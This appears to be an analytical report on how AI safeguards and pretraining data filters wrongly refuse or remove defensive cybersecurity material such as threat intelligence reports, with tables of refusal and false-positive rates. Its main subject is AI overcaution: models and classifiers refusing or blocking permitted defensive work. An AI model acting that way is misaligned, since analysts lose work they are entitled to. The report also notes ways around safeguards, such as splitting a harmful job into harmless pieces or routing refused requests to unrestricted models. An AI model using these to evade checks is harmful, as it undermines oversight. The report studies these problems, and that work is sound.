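With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. The company acknowledged that the safeguards get in the way of harmless users and gave them a button to retry a prompt on a less capable model. In July, Vaughan (2026) wrote that a flag in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could lead to a downgrade from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2 or a suppressed response.

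According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, companies that use the API can lose access for seven days to the models rated High or Critical for cybersecurity if suspicious activity passes a certain threshold. The restriction can affect the whole organisation unless the company labels its traffic with an identifier for each user. A security firm that omits the identifiers could therefore lose access for all its analysts because of one analyst's malware work. The firm can contact support if it needs access back sooner.

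Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the claim doesn't include a separate result for security requests.

### What verification changes

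In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised Trusted Access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table is based on OpenAI's help page as of November.

| Access | Who can get it | What changes | Work OpenAI lists for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Nothing | Secure code review, patching, general defence |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Malware analysis, detection engineering, incident response |
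| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, after a separate review | Fewer refusals on those models and on Astra, plus special cyber models | Penetration testing, exploit development |

An individual applying for Blue needs a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. If OpenAI approves the request, the user or an administrator still has to switch on the reduced refusals. The program covers only internal work, so a vendor that wants to summarise threat reports for its customers has to use a separate partner program.

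Before Astra's launch, OpenAI said it would give Blue users access to the model's advanced cyber abilities after an initial group of testers. In November, Astra still had its standard safeguards for Blue users, so an approved malware analyst had to choose between using OpenAI's strongest models and getting fewer refusals.

OpenAI says in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that its classifiers refuse approved users less often on malware analysis, reverse engineering and detection engineering, but it gives no figures. The safeguards still block credential theft, stealth, persistence, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

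The same announcement includes sample replies to a request for a working exploit for a published software flaw. An approved user got the exploit. An ordinary user got one of two replies. In one, the model declined but offered to write detection rules and log searches instead, which would be very useful to a defender. In the other, the classifier flagged the chat and showed a notice that only suggested rephrasing the request or applying for access.

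OpenAI's one published comparison of the tiers leaves out analysts' work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits, each model completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
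| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says Blue removes the separate guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol. Since that made almost no difference here, the model's own training must account for nearly all the refusals on these requests. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that only the guardrails blocked anything on less clear-cut questions. Requests about threat reports are probably more like those questions, so Blue may help analysts by much more than the half a percentage point gained here. OpenAI could check this by running the same comparison on malware analysis and detection tasks.

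Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program serves the same purpose, but the two companies have different defaults. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 allows everyone to reverse engineer malware and hunt for threats. OpenAI lists malware analysis under Blue, and in June it listed threat hunting beside red teaming as a use for its most permissive model. Under these policies, an analyst has less need for verification on Claude, although Hugging Face's experience suggests that the classifiers didn't always match Anthropic's policy.

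### Judging the content of a request

Irregular, a security lab that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability for OpenAI, proposed a different remedy in February 2026. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* summarises a framework by Linder and colleagues that rates the technical content of a request on five properties. The table gives illustrative ratings on these properties for two requests about the Copper Heron excerpt.

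| Property | Summarise the excerpt and list what to search for | Write a working Tallowbox |
|---|---|---|
| How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Almost none | A meaningful part |
| How much harm the attack could do | Low, or high if the rater considers the ransomware itself | High |
| How much expertise the answer contains | A beginner's | A practitioner's |
| How much it would help defenders | Moderately or significantly | Hardly at all |
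| How often legitimate users ask for it | Very often | Almost never |

Linder and colleagues give a similar example of a request to compare a traffic log with known malicious addresses and report the results. They rate this request as a significant benefit to defenders.

Even so, a summary could fail under the strictest of their sample policies, which allows only requests with low risk and at least a moderate defensive benefit. Under the framework, risk is either the average or the worst-case harm from the attacks an answer might support. The worst case for a ransomware report is a ransomware attack, so a cautious rater could rate a summary of it as high risk even though the summary would hardly help anyone carry out an attack. The strict policy leaves out how much an answer would help an attacker, which a policy for threat reports would have to include.

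The framework separates requests that ATT&CK treats as the same. Linder and colleagues compare a request to run a script whenever someone logs in to Windows with one to load software whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts. Both get the same ATT&CK label, but the experts rated the Windows request as less risky and more common among legitimate users. A safeguard that relied on ATT&CK codes would miss this difference.

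Human experts assigned these ratings and sometimes disagreed. Until someone trains a classifier to assign them, nobody can measure how often the framework would block a legitimate request. The framework also treats each prompt separately, so an attacker could split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. Linder and colleagues suggest combining the framework with different levels of access for verified users.

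### Models that the defender controls

Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, wants defenders to rely less on the providers' decisions. It uses the term "safety penalty" for the delay when a provider's safeguards block legitimate security work, and cites Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 as an example. Attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders gain less from accepting restrictions. It gives no measurements of the gap or of refusal rates, though it sensibly advises security teams to measure their own.

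Talos describes four ways to get more control, each with a drawback:

- A team can run a model on its own hardware, which is expensive and takes specialist staff.
- It can rent dedicated capacity for a model of its choice, but this is often scarce, and shared capacity may bring the provider's filters back.
- It can keep a commercial model and send refused requests to one it controls, although the two may interpret the same request differently.
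- An industry group can pay for a shared model, but its members would have to agree on rules and might all need the model during the same attack.

Automatic switching would also miss hidden refusals, such as an empty list of techniques.

OpenAI warns that reducing a model's safeguards also increases the risk of misuse and of misbehaviour by the model itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running without the usual safeguards. Talos accepts that safeguards are needed but wants the organisation using the model to set them. That would be difficult for a small security team, which may have less experience with AI agents than the provider.

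Cisco has a commercial interest here because it sells security products and data-centre equipment, and could profit if customers ran their own models. But it is also an OpenAI partner. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Cisco is one of the companies that may build OpenAI's models into their security products. The article reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates, which supports Talos's complaint, but it gives no figures for ordinary defensive work.

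### What a pretraining filter could use

A pretraining filter could adopt at least part of Irregular's approach. It could rate how much of an attack a document would help someone carry out and how useful the document is to defenders. It could then keep the Copper Heron report while removing working ransomware. It couldn't verify users, because the same training data serves everyone who later uses the model. It also couldn't offer appeals unless the developer published a list of what it removed and let the publishers of removed reports object before training began.

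How much verification and local control help defenders also depends on what the model has learned. Daybreak Blue removes safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training Sol further. If a filter had kept most threat intelligence reports out of Sol's training data, approved analysts would get fewer refusals, but the model would know less about attacks. Running an open-weight model on private hardware wouldn't make up for reports missing from its training data either. The developer could train a second model on the unfiltered data for verified defenders, but it would have to pay for much of the training twice.

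## Pretraining filters built so far and the errors they report

Researchers have published detailed tests of pretraining filters for biology, weapons of mass destruction and medicine, but there appears to be no published filter for cyber text. The existing filters show how a developer would probably build one, but their builders usually know little about the harmless text the filters remove.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute filtered out text related to biological threats. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, describes an Anthropic experiment in filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford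 (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to leave biology intact.

| Filter | What decides | Threshold | Share removed | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, strong version | A list of 6,178 terms | Two terms | 8.42% of pretraining documents, 9.36% of annealing documents | Recall 98%, precision 44% or 58%, on test documents |
| Biological threats, weak version | The same list, then a classifier for annealing documents | Two terms, then a score of 0.0105 | 8.42% of pretraining documents, 4.96% of annealing documents | Not measured on the real corpus |
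| CBRN weapons | A small fine-tuned language model | 0.939 | Not stated | F1 of 0.94 on synthetic documents |
| Medicine, whole documents | A classifier | The score with the highest F1, or one that removes a set share | 3% to 50% of tokens in the tests that varied the share | F1 of 0.941 |
| Medicine, single tokens | A classifier | As above | As above | F1 of 0.894 |

Annealing is the last part of pretraining, when developers train the model on a smaller and better set of texts. F1 combines precision and recall as follows:

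F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It says nothing directly about the false-positive rate, which also depends on how many harmless items the test contains.

### Lists of words and sites

Ordinary web cleaning has long used blocklists, mostly against pornography. C4, a web corpus that Google built in 2019, excluded every page containing any word from a public list of obscene words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that only about 31% of the excluded pages they sampled were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The rule removed 42% of pages in African American English but about 6% of pages in white-aligned English, and pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were among the most likely to be removed. Rathi and Radford cite the study as evidence that filters which remove whole documents also remove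 good text.

C4's blocklist of obscene words would rarely remove a threat intelligence report, since these reports contain few of them. But a list of attack terms would make the same kind of error as C4's list, removing pages that discuss attacks along with the pages it was meant to catch.

A site blocklist filters pages by address, without checking their text. For the RefinedWeb corpus, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) used selected categories of a public list from the University of Toulouse to block about 4.6 million domains, nearly all of them adult sites. They included the list's phishing and malware category and its small category for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic, but not its hacking category. FineWeb, a 2024 corpus from Hugging Face, also starts with a site blocklist, aimed at adult content. Rathi and Radford trained their models on an educational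 subset of FineWeb, so their own filter ran on text that had already passed this blocklist.

A phishing category should contain fake login pages and leave out a security company's article about them. But if a research blog that offers malware samples for download were wrongly placed in that category, the corpus would lose every report on that blog. Neither corpus's paper describes a check for this. The check would be easy because the Toulouse list and Malpedia's index, which links to thousands of threat intelligence reports, are both public.

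### The blocklist for biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues built a list of terms for a much narrower subject, biological risk. They started from papers collected for WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the biology papers, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers were in the hazardous ones. The resulting list includes "coronaviruses" and "phage library", but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

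On test documents from WMDP, most of them about biology, the list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. When the team added web pages to the test, precision fell to 44.0%. O'Brien and colleagues don't give false-positive rates, but these follow from the number of test documents they list:

| | WMDP documents | WMDP documents and web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
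| Harmless documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Hazardous and flagged (from recall) | about 9,590 | about 10,620 |
| Harmless and flagged (from precision) | about 6,860 | about 13,500 |
| False-positive rate | 53% | 69% |

The second rate looks worse mainly because of how the team chose the web pages. They had Llama label only pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so every harmless page was automatically a false positive. The test contained 6,637 of these pages, which almost exactly matches the rise in false positives from about 6,860 to 13,500. The 53% figure better reflects how the blocklist treats harmless writing close to its subject.

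The team didn't measure errors on the real corpus, but the same web pages can be used for a rough estimate. Across its training and test data, the team had Llama label about 75,000 flagged pages. Llama classified 8,538 as hazardous and 66,327 as harmless, so about 89% were false positives. The strong filter removed 8.42% of some 410 million pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. If the labelled pages were typical, roughly 30.6 million of those were harmless.

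That is about 7.5% of the corpus. The estimate depends on Llama having classified the text correctly and on the sample being representative, but most of the removed text would still be harmless even with a large error in either. The list's false-positive rate is therefore around 7.5% on web pages in general and around 53% on harmless documents that are mostly about biology.

O'Brien and colleagues accepted false positives in order to miss as little hazardous text as possible, and they write that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. Looking up words also takes very little compute, since it doesn't require running a model. A developer who wanted a quick cyber filter might well start with a similar list, and a threat intelligence report could easily contain two attack terms in its first sentence.

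### Classifiers trained on labelled documents

To reduce false positives, O'Brien and colleagues added a second stage. They trained ModernBERT-Large, a small model for tasks such as classifying text, on 198,184 labelled documents. These included hazardous papers, general biology papers, versions of both that a language model rewrote as lectures, exams or articles, and the web pages that Llama labelled.

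The classifier then reviewed the annealing documents that the blocklist had flagged. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, which is extremely low for a score between 0 and 1, with little tuning. This reduced the share of annealing data removed from 9.36% to 4.96%, so the classifier cleared about 47% of the documents it reviewed. It probably should have cleared more if 89% of flagged web pages were harmless, as Llama's labels indicated. But the annealing data contains many more scientific papers than the open web does, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

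Many documents were too long for the classifier, so the team split them into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. One alarming quotation could therefore remove a whole threat report. Chunks could hold up to 8,192 tokens, so a typical blog post would fit into one, but a long annual review of attacks would need several, any of which could get the whole review removed.

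Some of the filter's errors are obvious. After both stages, it removed a news story about oil prices during a wave of Covid-19 and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, neither of which would help anyone make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical writing about pandemics was a common source of false positives, and that most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless.

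Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier for CBRN text but had no labelled documents to test them on, so they generated some. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without refusal training. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules in its prompt, had an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on labelled examples had 0.94.

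These scores predicted performance on real text poorly. When the team used the small model to scan the corpus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check, a language model trained on the filtered text knew slightly more about CBRN weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. The small model worked better without the second check. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents may differ too much from the generated ones. That seems likely, because an answer to an exam question is short and covers one subject, while a web page can mention a nerve agent in a paragraph about a trial. A cyber filter tested on generated attack instructions and programming answers would have the same weakness, and neither kind of text would resemble a threat report.

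Precision also falls because harmful text is rare. A classifier with 94% precision and 94% recall on a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless documents would have about 1.5% precision in a corpus where one document in 1,000 is harmful. Anthropic could have avoided much of this drop by choosing a stricter threshold than the one behind the F1 score. The team also reviewed samples of the flagged text and found that they matched what the filter was meant to remove, which suggests the real precision was far higher than 1.5%. But the write-up doesn't report the size of those samples or the share of the corpus that the filter removed.

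### Removing tokens instead of documents

To avoid having to keep or discard whole documents, Rathi and Radford built a filter that labels each token (roughly, each word) and acts only on those about medicine. In one version, called loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, the model receives a placeholder instead of those tokens.

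Labels for single words are hard to get, so Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found about 600 features related to medicine in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule extends the label from a word such as "catheter" to the phrase around it.

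They then trained a smaller classifier, which needs less compute, on these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token because single words can be ambiguous. Their example is "virus", which could belong to virology or computer security. A word list matches both senses, so a biology filter based on one could catch security text by mistake, and a cyber filter could catch articles about disease.

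The token classifier's F1 of 0.894 and the document classifier's 0.941 aren't directly comparable, because the first is for single tokens with labels from the autoencoder and the second is for whole documents with labels from Claude Sonnet 4. A better comparison is between the language models trained after each kind of filtering. Rathi and Radford trained a series of these models, removing between 3% and 50% of the text. When two models were equally bad at predicting medical text, the one trained after token filtering was better at predicting biology text.

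The gap between token removal and document filtering grew with model size. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal left the model as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Document filtering left it only as weak as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less.

In the Copper Heron report, a token filter could hide the command that deletes backups and keep the advice to raise an alert when something deletes them, while a document filter would have to keep or drop both. But if the token filter's labels treated any description of an intrusion as dangerous, it could also hide every passage about the attack and leave only the publisher's name and some general advice. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens in a test, even though they had a comparatively clear boundary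 to draw.

Rathi and Radford also tested filtering with less accurate labels. Randomly flipping even a small share of the labels made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, provided the model is large enough to learn what it needs from the remainder. In subjects where harmful and harmless writing are hard to separate, this means removing more harmless text. They warn that this kind of filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

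### Effects on benign knowledge

By their builders' tests, all three filters did little damage to general ability. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text:

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological threats, no options shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
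| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models also still lacked knowledge of the removed subject after 10,000 steps of further training on it, while safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner. This durability is the main reason to filter, especially for open-weight models, whose users can remove refusal training.

In Anthropic's experiment, the score on harmful CBRN questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

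(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, or chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's token filters slightly lowered scores on biology questions but had no effect on other subjects.

These results are reassuring about general ability but are weak evidence about narrow subjects. The strong filter discarded about 30 million harmless documents, if the estimate from Llama's labels is roughly right, and the average general score fell by half a percentage point. Losing every threat intelligence report on Malpedia would hardly change scores on the same benchmarks. The experiments also kept the amount of training equal. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text. This is the right way to isolate the effect of the content, but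 it replaced the discarded text with more text on the common subjects that general benchmarks test.

A filtered model can still use information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to help write 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the paper's abstract. By analogy, a model trained without threat reports might still summarise the Copper Heron excerpt. But a non-expert with the abstract could answer the questions easily, so they don't test work that needs background knowledge.

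Document filtering can also cause refusals later. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained on document-filtered text refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Models trained on token-filtered text showed no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The experiment used small models and one subject, but it suggests that a crude pretraining filter could worsen over-refusal as well as remove knowledge.

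In a related test, models trained on data filtered to remove medical text could still recognise such text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. If the same happened with cyber text, a filtered model might recognise a question about malware but be unable to tell whether the user wanted to analyse malware or write it, a distinction that refusal training depends on.

Some of the loss may be reversible with little extra training. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. They found that most of the filter's effect builds up early in training, so a developer could add the dual-use text back without starting again. Training a public model and a separate one for verified defenders would therefore cost less than two complete training runs.

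### The cyber training that Opus 5 did not get

In the Opus 5 launch post, which Willison quotes, Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. In the July 2026 system card, it writes that it didn't deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill the model has probably comes from general improvement. These statements can sound like a description of a cyber filter. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 in similar terms.

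Neither statement about Opus 5 specifies a stage of training. "Tasks" most naturally means exercises that a model practises after pretraining, such as finding a flaw in a program and receiving a score. A developer could leave those out and still pretrain the model on thousands of threat intelligence reports. The card's account of the training data mentions cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification, but doesn't connect them with cyber text, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic filtered threat reports.

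The omission did little to hold back Opus 5 in tests. In a test of exploiting known Firefox flaws with safeguards off, Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8 and 221 for Mythos 5. In a second test, where models had to find and exploit flaws in open-source software, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80% and about twice Opus 4.8's rate.

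If cyber skill grows this quickly out of general coding ability, filtering out cyber text might not prevent it either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Such facts include the names of attack groups, their tools and their habits, which defenders use every day. Finding a flaw in source code depends much more on understanding code than on these facts. A filter could therefore remove much of the knowledge in threat reports and leave much of the dangerous skill in place, though nobody has published an experiment confirming this.

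### Errors on security text

None of these projects reports a false-positive rate for security text. Developers who filter for safety in their commercial models disclose even less. O'Brien and colleagues note that several companies mention filtering harmful text, but none gives precise details of how they filter, how much they remove or how well it works. In EleutherAI's summary of the work, *Deep Ignorance*, the team explains that it could be fairly open about its data because the filtered knowledge was only a stand-in for truly dangerous material. A company that filters out real attack methods would have more reason to keep its term list and removed documents private, and outsiders then couldn't check those documents for threat reports.

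The published errors include one security document. O'Brien and colleagues printed two randomly chosen StackExchange documents that the weak filter had removed from the annealing data. One was about sequencing RNA. In the other, a programmer asked how to obfuscate compiled .NET software to make it harder to reverse-engineer, and the reply listed tools for this. The question has nothing to do with biology, yet both the word list and the classifier flagged it. The paper doesn't explain why. One document isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that a filter for one danger can remove text about an unrelated subject.

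The mistake is odder because the classifier was trained on security text labelled harmless. O'Brien and colleagues took documents about offensive cybersecurity, which the WMDP project had collected for experiments in making models forget the subject, and added them to both the training and test data with that label. The blocklist's results therefore cover some security documents, but the team doesn't report those results separately.

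That label is correct for a biology filter. A developer building a cyber filter would probably reuse the same documents with the opposite label, since they are among the few ready-made collections of hazardous cyber text. The classifier would then need harmless examples that also describe attacks, just as the biology filter used general biology papers as harmless examples. Threat intelligence reports would be the natural choice, but only if the developer had already decided to keep them in the training data.

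## What refusal rates predict about filtering threat intelligence

No developer has published the share of threat intelligence reports that its pretraining filter removed. Refusal and block rates are the nearest substitute because they also measure how often a system mistakes harmless security text for an attack. How well they substitute depends on what each rate includes.

### The measured rates side by side

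| System and source | Items tested | Rate, and what it is a share of | Closeness to a threat report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B (Campbell and colleagues) | 2,390 requests from a student defence competition | 12.2% of requests refused | Low: short requests |
| CodeLlama-70B (Bhatt and colleagues) | Harmless requests chosen to look malicious, number not given | 70% of requests refused | Low: requests for technical help |
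| Eight newer models (Yang and colleagues) | 50 ambiguous forum questions, each put to all eight | 6% of 400 attempts refused or blocked, another 19% answered in part | Low: short questions |
| Fable 5 (anonymous test) | 120 exam questions in eight subjects | 36% of questions blocked, but none of the 15 on computer security | Low: exam questions |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | All users' sessions at launch | Under 5% of sessions had a fallback, right or wrong | Unknown: most users presumably never asked about security |
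| GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor (OpenAI) | Deliberately hard prompts and answers | 63% of flags on prompts and 76% of flags on answers were wrong | Unknown: OpenAI hasn't published the test cases |
| Claude Opus and Fable (Hugging Face) | A log of about 17,600 attacker actions | Much of the work refused, no count | Medium: real attack detail, little sign of a defensive purpose |
| LlamaGuard (study of underground forums) | Criminals' forum posts | Most hacking posts blocked | Medium: about attacks, but not written for defenders |
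| Biology blocklist (O'Brien and colleagues) | 12,884 harmless documents, mostly about biology | About 53% of documents flagged | Medium: whole documents close to the filter's subject, but not about security |
| Models on CyberSOCEval (Deason and colleagues) | 588 questions about 45 real reports | No refusal rate published | High: real reports |

The only test in the table that used real threat intelligence reports has no refusal rate, and averaging the other rows wouldn't supply one. Some of those rows don't contain a false-positive rate, because Anthropic's figure includes correct fallbacks and OpenAI's figures are shares of flags, which leave out every harmless item the monitor passed.

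Pooling the rows that do count harmless items doesn't give a useful rate either. The student requests and exam questions together had 334 refusals or blocks out of 2,510 (13.3%). If the anonymous tester had asked another 1,200 philosophy questions and Fable 5 had answered them all, the pooled rate would fall to 9.0% without any change in either system. A pooled rate is useful only if the items are a sample of the work it is meant to describe, and nobody chose these items to represent reading or filtering threat reports.

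In the sources, errors are more common on text close to the forbidden subject than on text in general. The competition study found a refusal rate of 34.3% for malware analysis, almost three times its overall rate. The biology blocklist flagged about 53% of harmless documents near its subject, about seven times the rate for harmless web pages (around 7.5%). The gap varies too much to predict its size for a cyber filter, but a developer should expect one.

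### How a low error rate can hide a large loss

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents, nearly all harmless, includes 100,000 threat intelligence reports, and the developer wants to keep every report. If a filter wrongly flags one million documents (0.1% of the corpus) and 30,000 of them are threat intelligence reports, it removes 30% of the reports, even though they make up only 3% of its false flags.

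The overall rate of false flags would barely change even if the filter removed every threat report. It would be 0.107%, compared with 0.097% if the filter kept them all, assuming the other 970,000 false flags stayed the same. A developer who checked 1,000 random documents from the corpus would probably find no threat reports. Running the filter on 400 known reports would work much better, because it would measure a 30% loss to within about 4.5 percentage points.

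Long reports face a further risk if the filter scores each passage and removes the whole document when any passage is flagged. As a second illustration, suppose a report has 40 passages and each has a 2% chance of a false flag. If the flags are independent, the chance of losing the report is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

The filter would remove about 55% of such reports if passages were flagged independently. Real passages aren't independent, because a report that includes one command often includes several. In the table, the average stays at 2% per passage and only the clustering of flags changes.

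| How false flags fall | Reports removed |
|---|---|
| Independently in each passage | 55% |
| In blocks of five passages that are always flagged together | 15% |
| Only in the most detailed tenth of reports, at 20% per passage | 10% |
| In all 40 passages of a report or in none | 2% |

Clustering lowers the total loss but concentrates it. In the third row, the filter removes nearly all of the most detailed tenth of reports, which defenders would learn most from. A developer therefore has to measure the loss by counting whole reports, because a passage-level error rate isn't enough to calculate it.

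The biology filter's chunks were long enough to fit most reports in full, so a filter that scored individual paragraphs would match the example more closely. If that filter removed only the flagged paragraphs, the average report would lose 2% of its text, regardless of how the flags clustered.

### Reasons to expect similar errors

Threat reports share their vocabulary with attacks, and a filter has little besides the text to tell them apart. Filters designed to miss as little as possible also tend to remove a great deal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects a model's behaviour, used a keyword filter to remove such writing. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, close to the 8.42% of documents that the biology blocklist removed. A similar list for cybersecurity would probably catch most threat reports, since cybersecurity is almost their only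 subject. But the researchers wrote that their filter was likely unsuitable for production training runs, so a commercial developer might not rely on one.

A more specific reason is that researchers have also used some of the models in the refusal studies to build filters. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to help build theirs, Chen and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of their classifiers, and both models refused some of the students' requests. If a model tends to mistake defensive text for an attack, a filter built with its labels could make the same mistake.

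The link between refusals and filtering errors may be weak, though. Deciding whether to help someone is a different task from labelling a document under written rules, and a model could refuse to write a password-guessing tool but still label an article about one correctly. Rewriting the labelling instructions is also much easier than retraining a model to change what it refuses. Nobody seems to have compared the two behaviours on the same security text.

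A filter also has no information about the user, so it might make more mistakes. But Campbell and colleagues found no sign that stating authorisation helped, so having less context may not increase mistakes by much.

### Reasons the rates may not carry over

A document's source is some evidence that it is legitimate, since an attacker can't easily publish on CISA's website, whereas anyone can tell a chatbot "I'm a defender." A filter's builders could exempt pages from government agencies and known security companies with little effort. That wouldn't protect independent researchers' blogs, and blogs full of code are probably the reports most at risk. It would still protect much of the literature, and refusal rates don't reflect that protection.

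A classifier's threshold can also greatly affect how much text a filter removes. When O'Brien and colleagues ran their biology classifier at two thresholds, the share of annealing documents removed fell from 4.96% at 0.0105 to 2.02% at 0.5. A refusal rate measured at one company's setting therefore can't predict the error rate of a filter that another company sets differently.

The same project suggests that developers may not need to accept so many errors. Using the blocklist alone throughout training lowered the average score on biological-threat questions from 39.7% to 29.9%. Adding the classifier, which returned some of the flagged documents to the training data, gave 30.5%, so keeping those documents weakened the protection very little. Harmful and harmless text may be harder to separate in cybersecurity than in biology, but caution alone would not justify a filter that removed 30% of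 threat reports.

Requests also differ from documents, so a model's refusal to write a password-guessing tool gives almost no information about how a filter would treat a report on a password-guessing attack.

A refused request fails, whereas a fact in a removed report may survive in other documents. Suppose a filter removes 30% of reports at random. A fact that appears in only one report has a 30% chance of disappearing, but with three reports the chance is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and with five it is about 0.2%. The filter would therefore be much more likely to erase the habits of an obscure group that one company described once than a well-known technique covered in many reports.

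In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much a model learns from the text that remains after filtering. They trained 800-million-parameter models with and without text on four subjects: virology, nuclear physics, the Lisp programming language and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers already grouped by subject, so the experiment didn't need a classifier to find them and gives no false-positive rate.

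In one version, the team labelled only half of the training data, so filtering left the unlabelled papers on these subjects in place. On average across the four subjects, the filtered model predicted text about them as well as an unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. Removing half the documents on a subject may therefore remove much less than half of what a model would have learned about it.

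This is only partly reassuring for threat reports. The result is an average for four subjects and measures how well the model predicts text, so it doesn't show whether the model could still help an analyst. A real filter also wouldn't remove reports at random. If it reacts to a particular command, it may remove every report that contains the command, along with any facts that appear only in those reports.

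The damage from complete removal also grows with model size. Roland and colleagues compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the larger the filtered model, the further it fell behind on the removed subjects. They suspect that small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more from the specialist documents. If so, an experiment on a small model would underestimate what a commercial model loses.

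The refusal rates are a good reason to test a filter separately on threat reports, but they predict poorly how the filter will perform. A filter that uses an off-the-shelf safety policy or a long list of attack terms could easily have a higher false positive rate than any refusal rate in the table. Developers could get a far lower rate by labeling threat reports as text to keep and checking the result.

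### When removing a report is an error

All these calculations assume that the filter should keep every threat report. A developer who wants to keep working attack commands out of a model could object that the filter should remove any report that contains one. The false-positive rate therefore depends on which reports count as harmless.

In an invented example, a filter removes 300 of 1,000 threat reports. A working command or code appears in 250 of the 1,000, and the filter removes 200 of those. Experts judge that only 50 of the 250 would teach a model something an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere, and the filter removes 40 of those 50.

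| What counts as an error | Reports that should stay | Wrongly removed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing any threat report | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Removing a report without working attack detail | 750 | 100 | 13% |
| Removing a report that wouldn't help attackers much | 950 | 260 | 27% |

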